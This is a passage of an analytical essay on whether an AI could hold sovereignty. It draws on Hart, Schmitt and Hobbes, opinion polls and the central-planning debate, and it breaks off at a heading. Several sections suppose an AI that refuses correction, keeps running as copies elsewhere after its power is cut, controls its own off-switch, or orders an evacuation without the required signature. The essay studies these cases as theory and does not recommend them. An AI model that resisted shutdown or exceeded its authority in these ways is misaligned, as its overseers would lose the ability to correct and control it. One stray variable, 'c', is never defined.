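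The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that habitual obedience is not enough to make law. A bank clerk who hands money to a gunman obeys him, but the gunman has not made a law, and he would not make one by robbing the bank every week. People also react differently when someone breaks a rule than when someone departs from a habit. Many people drink coffee in the morning, but nobody criticises a neighbour who drinks tea. If a rule forbids parking at the hospital entrance, people think they are right to criticise a driver who parks there, and they cite the rule as their reason. Hart called this attitude of treating a rule as a standard for oneself and others the internal point of view.

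A legal system needs one rule in particular, which Hart called the rule of recognition. It tells officials how to identify the law. In a simple monarchy it might say that whatever the king enacts is law, and in most modern states it is a complicated mixture of constitution, statute and precedent. No higher rule makes it valid. It exists because judges and other officials in fact use it. Hart set two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist:

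- The population generally obeys the rules that the system's tests identify as law.
- Officials accept the rule of recognition as a common standard for their own conduct and one another's.

Ordinary people need only obey, for whatever reason, though Hart thought a society in which only officials held the internal point of view would be deplorable.

For an AI to make law on Hart's account, judges, police officers and clerks would have to treat "the system enacted it" as a sufficient reason to apply a decree, and think that a colleague who ignored one had done something wrong. If they complied only because the AI controlled the payroll, it would have de facto power over them, as a gunman has over his victim, but no legal authority. The judges who ruled on Diella in Albania used a rule of recognition that does not include software.

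Officials might apply every decree of an AI because a statute told them to. Under their rule of recognition, the parliament that passed the statute would then still be the ultimate source of law. Or they might have come to accept the AI's word as law in itself. An observer could easily mistake one case for the other, because the officials' everyday work would look the same in both.

Hart's theory creates a difficulty for a government with no human staff. Accepting a rule is an attitude, and if software replaced the judges and clerks as well as the ruler, nobody would be left in office to hold that attitude. One could reply that the software only needs to apply the rule and flag departures from it. Searle would call that a simulation of acceptance. This objection is stronger against a fully automated state than against a machine ruler with human officials, because the whole institution depends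 on acceptance being real. It could be met if the general public accepted the rule of recognition themselves, which is more than Hart asked of them.

### What people say they would accept

*European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), by Spain's IE University, found that 51% of Europeans surveyed supported giving seats in parliament to an algorithm, which is the best-known figure on this subject. The university surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States in January 2021, or about 250 per country if the split was even. Respondents belonged to recurrent survey panels and received small non-cash rewards.

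In Europe, support was highest in Spain (66%) and Italy (59%). Over 60% of those aged 25 to 34 across Europe were in favour, while most of those over 55 were against. In China 75% supported the idea, and in the United States 60% opposed it.

IE University asked respondents about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that "would have access to your data to maximise your interests". It announced the result as *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, which is not what it had asked. The question's wording also meant that respondents did not have to judge whether the algorithm would be on their side. They could be strongly or somewhat for or against, and the published results include no "don't know". The other members could also outvote an algorithm that held only some of the seats, so it would be far from sovereign.

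Other answers in the same survey suggest that support among the 51% was not firm. Only about a third of the Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for deciding on their welfare payments or a work visa, and a quarter preferred an AI for a mortgage decision. It is odd that more people wanted algorithms in parliament than wanted them making these decisions. Perhaps some respondents were expressing a low opinion of politicians, since Europeans in the survey ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy.

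The university's other surveys don't form a trend, because the questions changed. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reported on a question about who should make important decisions about running the country, while its *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) covered a question about bosses. In the 2025 survey, conducted that October among 3,010 adults in ten countries, 90% of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. Because the AI was described as flawless, they weren't objecting to the prospect of mistakes.

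Experiments can test perceived legitimacy more directly than polls because they compare different arrangements. For *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), Starke and Lünich ran an online experiment that varied how large a role algorithms played in European Union policymaking. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants judged three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens have a say (input), whether the process is sound (throughput) and whether the results are good (output). All three measure what people believe, and so measure legitimacy in the sociological sense.

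The existing arrangements scored highest on input. On process and results, participants rated a hybrid of humans and algorithms no differently from the existing arrangements. Decision-making by algorithm alone came last on all three, even on results, where machines are supposed to have an advantage. The experiment predates the chatbots that most people now know, so opinions may have shifted, but newer data also show a gap between how people rate machines that help humans decide and machines that rule.

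Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Many more would let it assist, including 34% in hiring and 26% in parole. The survey used an online quota sample weighted to match the population. This is less reliable than a random sample, but the sampling method probably doesn't explain such a lopsided result.

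According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 41% of likely US voters under 40 would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49% would oppose it. The pollster surveyed 1,496 people in autumn 2025. Support was lower for letting an AI determine individual rights (36%) or control the world's largest militaries (35%).

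Each of these questions had an introduction that encouraged a yes answer. The first introduction stated that many Americans are unhappy with how effective their officials and politicians are, and the military one stated that the AI's purpose would be to reduce deaths from war. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* names the sponsor as the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that partnered with the website StoppingSocialism.com on the survey. Even with the introduction, more respondents strongly opposed the first proposal (34%) than strongly supported it (20%).

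In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures in which AI has gone well. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 65% opposed a world without work, which only 20% welcomed. The blogger Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, recounts that about two-thirds turned down a life like that of well-cared-for pet dogs, blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting what AI companies regard as success.

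That seems right, but the wording matters here too. Few people like being compared to a dog, and the comparison pushes respondents towards "no" about as strongly as "maximise your interests" pushes them towards "yes". The pollster, Blue Rose, also has a political history. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, attacked an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, citing a final slide about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". This is a reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the November figures are wrong. The Rutgers survey, in which different researchers asked blander questions, points in the same direction.

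### Approval and obedience

A poll about a hypothetical ruler records people's opinions of it but doesn't show whether they would obey it. Half of the young voters in the Rasmussen survey disapproved of President Trump's performance, but he was still the president. People pay taxes to governments they voted against, because they think they should or because they want to avoid prison.

Many people already use AI despite worrying about it. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, yet half said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use it. Using a chatbot at work is different from obeying a ruler, but it shows that people can come to rely on something that worries them without anyone asking for their approval.

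Approval can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with the AI itself. Rutgers University found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, this had changed to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence had hardly changed, at 46%. If an AI ruler relied on popular approval, its supporters and opponents might switch sides at the next election.

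Obedience can survive low approval because each person's choice depends on what others seem likely to do. In *De Cive*, an earlier book, Hobbes half-suggests that even God's power might depend partly on people's recognition of it. *The constitution of power through recognition* (2025) uses that passage to distinguish two ways subjects can help make a sovereign powerful, by recognising its right and by recognising its power. The second does not require anyone to think the ruler legitimate. If a shopkeeper expects the bank, the police and her customers to follow the AI's decrees, she has good reason to follow them herself, and the others reason the same way about her. A country could therefore obey an AI even if 59% of its people had told a pollster they did not want it.

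The process also works in reverse. If people obey a ruler only because others do, they may all stop at once when they begin to doubt that the others will keep obeying. On Hart's account, officials' doubts would matter most, but none of these polls surveyed judges, police officers or tax collectors separately.

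## Who has the last word when the AI and its operators disagree

Officials could carry out an AI's decrees for years without anyone learning whether the AI was the highest authority or only worked for whoever was. They would find out when the AI and its operators gave conflicting orders.

### Schmitt and the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt began *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that meeting it requires suspending the whole legal order, so most emergency decrees don't qualify. Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* recounts that scholars still disagree about how closely his theory is tied to his support for the Nazis.

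Schmitt starts from the fact that laws are general and presuppose a fairly normal situation. A rule that tenants must get thirty days' notice, for example, makes little sense in a town under shellfire with no working court. Nobody can list in advance every kind of emergency or every measure that might be needed to end one, so a constitution can at most name the person who is to act. That person must decide whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Existing law cannot answer those questions, so Schmitt holds that whoever decides them is sovereign. If the constitution names nobody, the sovereign is whoever can in fact get such a decision obeyed.

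One can easily use Schmitt's account of the exception to argue against machine rulers: rules cannot foresee every emergency, and a machine only follows rules, so a human must decide on the exception. Schmitt's language encourages this reading. He wrote that in the exception real life breaks through "the crust of a mechanism that has become torpid by repetition". George Schwab, the book's translator, says in his introduction that Schmitt wanted to restore the personal element in sovereignty.

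### Whether a machine only follows rules

The first premise is hard to deny, and the second fits older software well. A flood-warning program might have an instruction to sound the sirens if the river passes six metres. If the dyke cracks while the river is at five metres, the program does nothing, because nobody wrote an instruction about cracks.

By contrast, a trained model will produce an answer to almost any description. If someone describes a cracked dyke, a broken-down ferry and a hospital on the wrong bank, it will propose what to do, although no programmer considered that combination.

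The computer obeys the laws of arithmetic as it works, but those aren't rules about dykes, just as the chemical laws that a minister's brain obeys aren't rules about evacuations. The argument applies only to machines that follow rules as a clerk follows a manual and get stuck when the manual runs out, so it doesn't apply to learned models.

The model's answer may be bad, and it will probably be worst in situations unlike its training. That is a good reason to keep a human in charge, but it is a separate question from whether the model is sovereign. Schmitt agreed with Hobbes that authority, not truth, makes law, so on his theory a disastrous decision on the exception is still the sovereign's decision.

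The objection is partly right, because people chose the model's objective (what counted as a good score) and its training examples, and limited which outputs the surrounding software would carry out. If they rewarded answers that put lives before costs, they influenced the evacuation decision years earlier, without having heard of this river. That influence alone doesn't make them sovereign. A prince's tutor also shapes how the prince will judge things as king, but can't teach him again once he rules. Developers who have lost access to the model are in the same position, but those who can still retrain it have continuing power over it.

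Schwab divides Schmitt's decision into three questions: who decides that there is an exception, who decides on the measures, and who decides that order has returned. Suppose the law lets an AI give any order it likes once a minister has declared an emergency, and until she ends it. The AI then decides only on the measures. Schmitt calls such a ruler a commissarial dictator, who defends an existing constitution on somebody else's commission, as the Roman dictator did. A sovereign dictator uses the crisis to replace the constitution. The AI would come much closer to sovereignty if it could decide for itself that the emergency was not over.

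### The override test

Hobbes's test for who is sovereign does not require an emergency. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he argued that a king is not superior to anyone who can limit his power, and "he that is not superior, is not supreme". Sparta's kings led its armies, but Hobbes held that the sovereigns were the ephors, the magistrates who could check the kings.

If A can cancel B's decisions but B can't cancel A's, B is not supreme. A may not be supreme either, because a third party, C, may be able to cancel A's decisions. A party is supreme only if it can cancel every other party's decisions and no other party can cancel its own, and there may be no such party.

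One has to apply the test both to what the law allows, which shows who has supreme legal authority, and to what would actually happen, which shows who has de facto power.

### An evacuation order

Suppose a government's AI orders 300,000 people to leave a port at two in the morning because it expects the dyke to fail. A statute lets it give such orders. Messages go to every phone, the traffic signals turn the main roads one-way, and the police start knocking on doors, but five parties want to stop the evacuation.

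| Who objects | What they can do | What might defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinet | Rescind the order and recall the police | The police keep following the AI |
| The company that owns the model | Change its instructions, retrain it or withdraw it | The company no longer controls access to the running copies |
| The data-centre operator | Cut the power | Copies run elsewhere |
| A court | Declare the order unlawful | Officials ignore the ruling |
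| The army | Close the roads | Soldiers refuse to do it |

Stopping the AI does not cancel its order. If the operator cuts the power at ten past two, the messages have already gone out and the police have their instructions, so the evacuation continues until someone whose authority the police recognise calls it off. The operator can prevent the AI's next order, but it cannot recall this one or give orders of its own, so it has power over the AI but does not rule the city. Much the same is true of the company.

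We can find out who is supreme by comparing the parties in pairs and asking whose instruction the police, drivers and soldiers would follow if the two conflicted. In an ordinary constitutional state, the cabinet commands the army and prevails over the AI, but the court prevails over the cabinet if the cabinet has broken the law. Parliament can change the statute that the court applied, and whoever can amend the constitution can bind parliament. None of the five objectors is supreme, and the AI is an official under the cabinet.

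Who has the last word depends on the circumstances. If soldiers close the roads against the wishes of the cabinet and the court, and everyone gives way, the army has supreme power, whatever the law says. If the company is abroad, beyond the reach of the cabinet and the court, it can withdraw the AI whenever it likes. The company still isn't sovereign, because ministers can have the police announce their orders without the AI, but they would probably be careful not to annoy the company.

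For the AI to be supreme, all five objectors must fail to stop it. The police would have to ignore the cabinet and the court, and the soldiers would have to ignore their generals. The company would have to find that its access no longer worked, and cutting the power would have to make no difference. The AI would also still need people or machines to drive the buses. It isn't supreme if even one objector can reliably stop it and it cannot stop that objector.

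Sometimes nobody is supreme. Suppose the court can annul the cabinet's orders, the cabinet commands the army, and the army could ignore the court. Each prevails over one of the others and loses to the third. Such a state may run for years because nobody provokes a conflict among them. But if half the police follow the cabinet and half follow the AI, the city has no sovereign until one side gives way.

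The answer to Schmitt's question of who decides on the exception depends on whether anyone can overrule the AI afterwards, which comparing the parties in pairs can miss. Suppose the statute requires a minister's signature for moving more than 100,000 people, and the AI goes ahead without it because the minister doesn't answer her phone. If officials carry out the order and nobody can reverse it or withdraw the AI's powers afterwards, the AI has decided on the exception. If parliament can withdraw those powers next month, the AI has only overstepped its authority, and parliament has kept the last word even though it wasn't sitting when the AI acted.

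### The power to dissolve

The law also provides a kind of override that doesn't require access to the AI's computers. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that a state can dissolve any corporation it has created, so every corporation already has an off-switch. An AI that held its powers through a company, such as the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, would therefore be subject to a state.

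Alexander and Simon are more concerned with AI systems that the law might one day recognise as natural persons with a right to continue existing. They argue that American law could still require an off-switch for such systems. Operators could suspend a system while storing its current state and its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Suspension would restrict the system's liberty, as quarantine or pretrial detention restricts a human being's, but would not destroy the system. A switch that permanently deleted the system would be much harder to justify.

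These arguments concern AI systems that operate under a state, and they are weaker when the AI is the ruler. A company registrar can strike off a ruling AI's company only if the registrar doesn't answer to the AI. Dissolving the company also leaves its software running, so the override works only if officials then stop obeying the software. Alexander and Simon accept that switching off a system that actively resists may be difficult whatever its legal status.

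A temporary suspension is also more serious for a ruler than for a citizen. In *De Cive*, Hobbes imagines a king who entrusts his authority to someone while he sleeps and cannot wake until that person consents. He says such a king loses his power and his life at once. An AI that only its operators can restart is in a similar position. It stops ruling when they suspend it, even though its weights may be safe on a disk.

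### The correction dilemma

The override test creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a sovereign AI that stays under control. Correcting an AI means stopping it, changing its instructions or retraining it, even when this conflicts with its current aims. An AI that its operators can correct is not sovereign. It may be sovereign if nobody can correct it, but then nobody can repair its mistakes. The dilemma is the same whether the AI took the override away or a legislature deliberately gave it up, as some writers propose.

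An AI that could refuse correction but never does would still be sovereign, just as a king who always takes his council's advice is still a king if he could reject it. Its operators could override it only for as long as it let them. Until it refused, it would look to an observer exactly like an AI that cannot refuse.

A sovereign AI's promise to accept a shutdown wouldn't add much security. Hobbes held that a monarch's promise is void if keeping it would damage his supreme power, because by holding on to that power he shows that he never meant to give up what it requires. On this account, the promise would not bind the AI.

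The dilemma is therefore about what the operators can do, and the AI's willingness to cooperate doesn't resolve it. The dilemma seems sound when two parties disagree about one question and one must prevail. It describes whole governments less convincingly, because a legal power to override can be nearly useless in practice, and a state can give different parties the last word on different questions.

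### Overrides that nobody uses

A minister who has not rejected an AI's advice in ten years may still be able to override it. Disuse alone doesn't destroy that power. Hobbes thought that if a ruler could end a custom with a word and doesn't, his silence is a sign that he wants it to continue. But this applies to the minister only if people could still carry out an order to override the AI. After ten years, the police may no longer know the minister's authorisation code, and the engineers who could work the flood gates by hand may have retired.

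Britain's membership of the European Union is evidence that an unused power can survive. In *Wrestling with Popular Sovereignty*, Levinson (2017) recalls the British prime minister Edward Heath's assurance in 1972 that joining would not erode essential national sovereignty. Levinson thinks this was true only in the sense that Britain could still leave. Britain did not use that power until the referendum of 2016, more than forty years later. But it kept its own parliament, courts and civil service throughout. A country that had let an AI replace those institutions would find it much harder to take back control.

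Dependence on an AI can weaken the power to override it, even when the off switch works perfectly. Suppose the cabinet can turn the AI off, but doing so stops pensions and leaves hospitals without schedules. Ministers will then use the switch only when a bad decision would do more harm than the shutdown. As the country relies on the AI for more things, a shutdown becomes more harmful, so ministers will let more bad decisions stand. They would still hold supreme authority and could stop a catastrophe, but they would have lost control of most ordinary decisions.

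A government could keep c low by maintaining a second system or trained staff. It could also estimate c by switching the AI off for one day each year.

### Holding sovereignty without governing

In *The Sleeping Sovereign*, the historian Richard Tuck distinguishes holding sovereignty from governing. The sovereign settles the fundamental laws, and the government does the rest. Tuck finds the distinction in Bodin and, above all, in Rousseau, who would have left even decisions about war to the government. Rousseau told the citizens of Geneva that they were merchants and artisans, too busy to govern as the ancients had, but he warned that if they gave up public duties altogether, they would lose their freedom. Tuck thinks most modern states work roughly this way, with voters approving constitutional changes by plebiscite and elected assemblies passing ordinary laws.

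If this is right, an AI could run every ministry while the people remained sovereign. It would accept correction, as the first half of the dilemma requires, while doing nearly all the governing. In *De Cive*, Hobbes works out when such an arrangement leaves the people sovereign. He compares a people between assemblies to a sleeping king, who keeps his power without using it. He then imagines a people that elects a ruler for a limited time and asks what arrangements it has made to meet again.

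| What the people arranged | Who is sovereign, according to Hobbes | An equivalent for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| No further meeting | The ruler, who can also choose a successor | A law transfers government to the AI and provides no way to review it |
| A meeting after the ruler's death | The people; the ruler only has the use of their power | Voters choose a new government when the model retires |
| Meetings during the ruler's term | The people, who can dismiss the ruler early | Voters review the AI on fixed dates and can remove it |
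| Meetings only if the ruler calls them | The ruler, whatever the ruler has promised | Voters can review the AI only if it agrees |

An off-switch whose signal has to pass through software the AI controls works only if the AI allows it. It therefore belongs in the last row, even though it may look like an override on the wiring diagram.

Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist of Hobbes's time, rejected the distinction between sovereignty and government. Huq explains in *The People Reconsidered* (2016) that Grotius thought powers with the same effects should have the same name. If an AI made every decision for fifty years and the people never intervened, he would have good reason to call the AI sovereign. Tuck's side can answer that the effects differ once the people intervene, and that a ruler who expects a review may govern differently beforehand.

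Hobbes's test is so strict that the American people may fail it, because they cannot amend the federal constitution without the consent of Congress or the states. On one reading Huq draws from Tuck, they acted as sovereign once, when they adopted the constitution, which then "radically dissolved" them. Levinson describes them as in a coma, and contrasts them with voters in states such as California, who can recall officials. This view may be too gloomy, since a lasting majority could still get its way through elections. But the example suggests that a right to review an AI is worth little if the AI, or a body it controls, decides when the review happens.

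People who let an AI govern and later vote on whether to keep it need to know how it has governed. Rousseau wanted citizens to vote with "adequate information." If the AI had run the statistical office and the news services for a generation, voters would have to rely on it for the facts about its own record. They might not know when they should dismiss it, even though they had the power to do so.

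### Dividing the last word

Many constitutions give nobody the last word on everything. Under Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919, the president could declare an emergency and take exceptional measures, but parliament could demand that he end them. Schmitt thought such arrangements only hid the question of who was sovereign. Hobbes denied that a mixed government gives its subjects more freedom. He wrote that they are as subject as they could be while the parts of the government agree, and that disagreement between the parts means civil war.

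Experience mostly contradicts Hobbes here, since many states with divided powers have gone for generations without a civil war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Schmitt on the grounds that nobody in many Western democracies seems able to suspend the law altogether, yet it would be implausible to conclude that these countries have no legal order.

An AI could therefore have the last word on one matter, such as when to open the flood gates. The correction dilemma would then apply to each matter separately. Nobody could correct the AI's decisions about the gates, but a minister could still overrule it on evacuations.

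It can be hard to decide where one matter ends and another begins. Opening the gates may flood farmland, close the port and force a village to move, so a farmer could argue that the decision was really about property. In most constitutional states a court settles such disputes, and it can shrink the AI's share of power by narrowing what counts as a decision about the gates.

Cases that nobody thought to assign to either the AI or its operators are harder still. Schmitt describes a dispute over whether the member states of the German Empire were sovereign after 1871. The jurist Max Seydel argued that they were, because the constitution listed the empire's powers and left the states' powers unlimited in principle. By this reasoning, a legislature that wanted its AI to remain an official rather than become a sovereign should list the AI's powers and leave everything else to humans.

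## What a central ruler needs to know about a population

A ruler can have final authority without knowing what is going on, but the less it knows, the less it can usefully decide from the centre. A government that orders 300,000 people out of a port needs to know where the buses are, which roads are under water and who can't walk. Bodin admitted that princes relied on what other people told them, but he still thought them sovereign.

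Economists have argued for a century about how much a central authority can know, using the hardest case, a state that runs an entire economy. An AI sovereign wouldn't have to do that, since it could leave decisions about goods like shoes to the people who make them and still hold supreme authority. But it would face the same difficulties on a smaller scale with anything it did decide centrally, such as where to put hospital beds.

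### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the socialist calculation debate in 1920. Suppose a state owns every mine, mill and railway and wants to build a bridge. Its engineers know that either steel or concrete would hold, but not which is cheaper, because the real cost of the steel is whatever else people could have made with it. In a market, the price of steel is a rough guide to that cost, since other buyers are bidding for the same steel. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises the argument that no genuine market price for such goods can form without private owners.

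Mises also thought the task too big for any one mind. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) quotes a 1922 passage in which he wrote that not even the greatest genius could directly judge the relative importance of countless materials and machines. An AI might escape this second objection, since it concerns human limits, but intelligence alone would not let it escape the first.

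The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planner needs prices but doesn't need a real market to get them. A planning board could announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to treat it as fixed. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and cut it if steel piled up. Economists already had a theoretical model in which an auctioneer adjusts prices until supply equals demand in every market. According to Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, Lange and his ally Abba Lerner gave the auctioneer's job to the planner. Lange's proposal was in effect an algorithm, and Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* recounts that he saw the market itself as a computing machine that would soon be obsolete.

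In answer to Lange, Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) granted that if a planner had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic, but argued that no one has them all. Many of these facts concern "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a worker knows that a machine stands idle, and a shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Many such facts would be out of date by the time they reached the capital. Later economists in Hayek's tradition add that much useful knowledge is tacit, so people can act on it but can't put it into words.

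Hayek used tin to illustrate how a market copes with scarcity. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications because each producer has to watch only a few numbers.

### The arithmetic of a national plan

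Even with all the facts, the planner would still have to calculate the plan. The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out how long that would take in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), using linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning production. The planner chooses the quantity of each good to get the largest weighted total within the limits of the available labour and materials. The method is linear because it assumes that twice as many sheets need exactly twice as much cotton. Somebody has to choose the weights, and people disagree about them, but Shalizi set that aside at first.

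The best guarantee for solving such a problem is that the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If m grows along with n, the time grows as n to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Settling for a rougher plan saves very little, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

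In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a linear problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously cut to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With a thousand locations, the plan must set 12 billion quantities. Solving time grows much faster than the number of quantities, so one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

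Current hardware changes this answer a great deal. A good desktop in 2012 did at most about 10¹¹ operations a second, while the largest supercomputers now do more than 10¹⁸, ten million times as many. If the smaller problem took three minutes on the desktop, the larger one would take about 180,000 years on the desktop and about a week on the supercomputer. That assumes the program uses the machine perfectly. Programs of this kind spend much of their time moving data, and at one per cent efficiency the supercomputer would need nearly two years.

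However, a thousand locations is a low number, and the plan must also specify dates for goods such as milk. If it covered a million combinations of place and time, even the perfectly efficient supercomputer would take more than 500 million years. The thousand-year estimate therefore depends mostly on how finely the planner distinguishes one good from another, and a planner can always get an answer by making fewer distinctions.

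A planner could stock the shops and let people choose, as Lange intended, so it wouldn't need a separate equation for each person and each good. Some estimates are much more discouraging because they count all of those equations. Boboc's *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* cites a calculation by Lucas Engelhardt that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations, one for each good for each person, which would take the leading supercomputers 10.5 quintillion years.

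Real production is also not always linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and Shalizi points out that no general method handles such fixed costs quickly. Theorists have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that a particular problem is hard. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. Planning with fixed costs may well remain intractable, since a method can beat exponential time and still be far too slow. The refutation doesn't affect linear planning, whose difficulty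 never depended on the hypothesis.

A planner can speed up the computation by splitting the economy into many small problems and having separate computers solve them, each ignoring most of what the others do. Shalizi notes that each computer then looks very much like a firm, and the mismatches between them look like the disorder of a market. If the computers exchange prices to reduce the mismatches, the planner has more or less recreated the market it was replacing.

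### Whether AI can collect local knowledge

Hayek's argument was about facts that never reach the planner, so better ways of collecting facts might answer it, but faster arithmetic doesn't. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) raised this possibility in a newspaper column, arguing that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's case. According to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), Martin Sandbu went further in the *Financial Times*, arguing that recent AI overturns the debate's assumptions and makes a socialist economy possible.

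Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful argument that AI favours central control. They model a company with a headquarters and N branches, of which headquarters can keep track of K. Let λ be the number of times more productive a branch manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates all the branches, and let α be the share of her usual contribution that she could achieve without headquarters. If local knowledge can travel and the branches are alike, central ownership produces more in total whenever

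λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés, coordination must make effort about twelve times as productive before centralising is certain to be the better arrangement. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a gain of a little over 20% is enough. But if managers cannot transfer their knowledge, the branches in the model do better when the managers own them. The dispute is therefore about how much of people's knowledge a machine can acquire.

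Boettke argues in *The Wisdom of the Market* that nobody can turn a shopkeeper's understanding of her customers into data for an AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in effect reply with the example of Walmart, whose headquarters analyses sales at every till and can know more about a town's tastes than a local grocer. They also describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s had a central system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The evidence on shopkeepers favours Brynjolfsson and Hitzig.

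Walmart's example doesn't show that a state could plan everything. Walmart buys its goods and rents trucks at market prices, so markets have already solved Mises's problem for it. Davidson argues that planning inside a company works only because markets exist outside it. A ruler that abolished those markets would have no good way to decide whether to build a bridge out of steel, even with a record of every sale.

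A central ruler also needs some knowledge that nobody has yet. A woman who has never seen an electric bicycle can't report what she would pay for one, and her past purchases may be a poor guide. She finds out when she has to choose between the bicycle and a holiday. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens some kinds of planning but says that prediction is not discovery, and that simulated prices lack the property, profit and loss behind real ones. This argument seems right for new products but weaker for familiar ones, where prediction may be all the planner needs. An AI ruler could also get the knowledge by letting people trade and watching what happens, but it would have to give up the plan.

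AI could also move knowledge from central to local decision-makers. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that headquarters hold a lot of tacit knowledge, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. With AI, a café owner might forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Similarly, a town council with a good model might no longer need the ministry's experts. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about command economies.

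Some people who build AI agree with Hayek. The AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), wrote that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" and that a centralised intelligence faces the same difficulty as a central planner. Not all the doubts come from admirers of markets. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* lists plugging AI models into a planning apparatus among the left's familiar reflexes.

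Nobody has tested this on a whole economy, and the simulations so far don't settle it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with simulated markets in invented economies of 150 sectors. On a combined measure of shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.11 in the five test economies and the ordinary market 0.31. But Fernández Salguero lists several reasons not to trust the margin. The planner, unlike the firms, could use the table showing what each industry needs from the others. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. And in a typical run about 41% of sectors had no firms, which would itself cause shortages in the market.

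### What Cybersyn did

Project Cybersyn in Chile, the best-known attempt to manage an economy by computer, was more modest than its reputation. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over many companies and wanted to know how they were doing. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed the system with Chilean engineers between 1971 and 1973. Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a program on a mainframe checked whether each figure was within its normal range. If one wasn't, the system alerted the factory's manager, and it was to alert higher officials only if the problem continued.

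In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to find out which places were short of food and fuel and which trucks were still running, which helped them keep supplies moving. The network was useful that month because people could exchange messages quickly, and it would have been just as useful without the mainframe.

Cybersyn can't show much about whether planners could do what markets do, though Quoth the Raven's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* recounts that it seemed clear at first glance that they could not. The project didn't try to replace markets, and it never set prices or drew up a national plan. Its computer model of the Chilean economy remained an experiment, and the operations room that appears in most photographs was only a prototype. Belshaw, in *Dark Tech and Project Cybersyn*, mentions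 interference by the United States and political tension within Chile among the project's troubles. The military coup of September 1973 ended it after two years.

### Making a society legible

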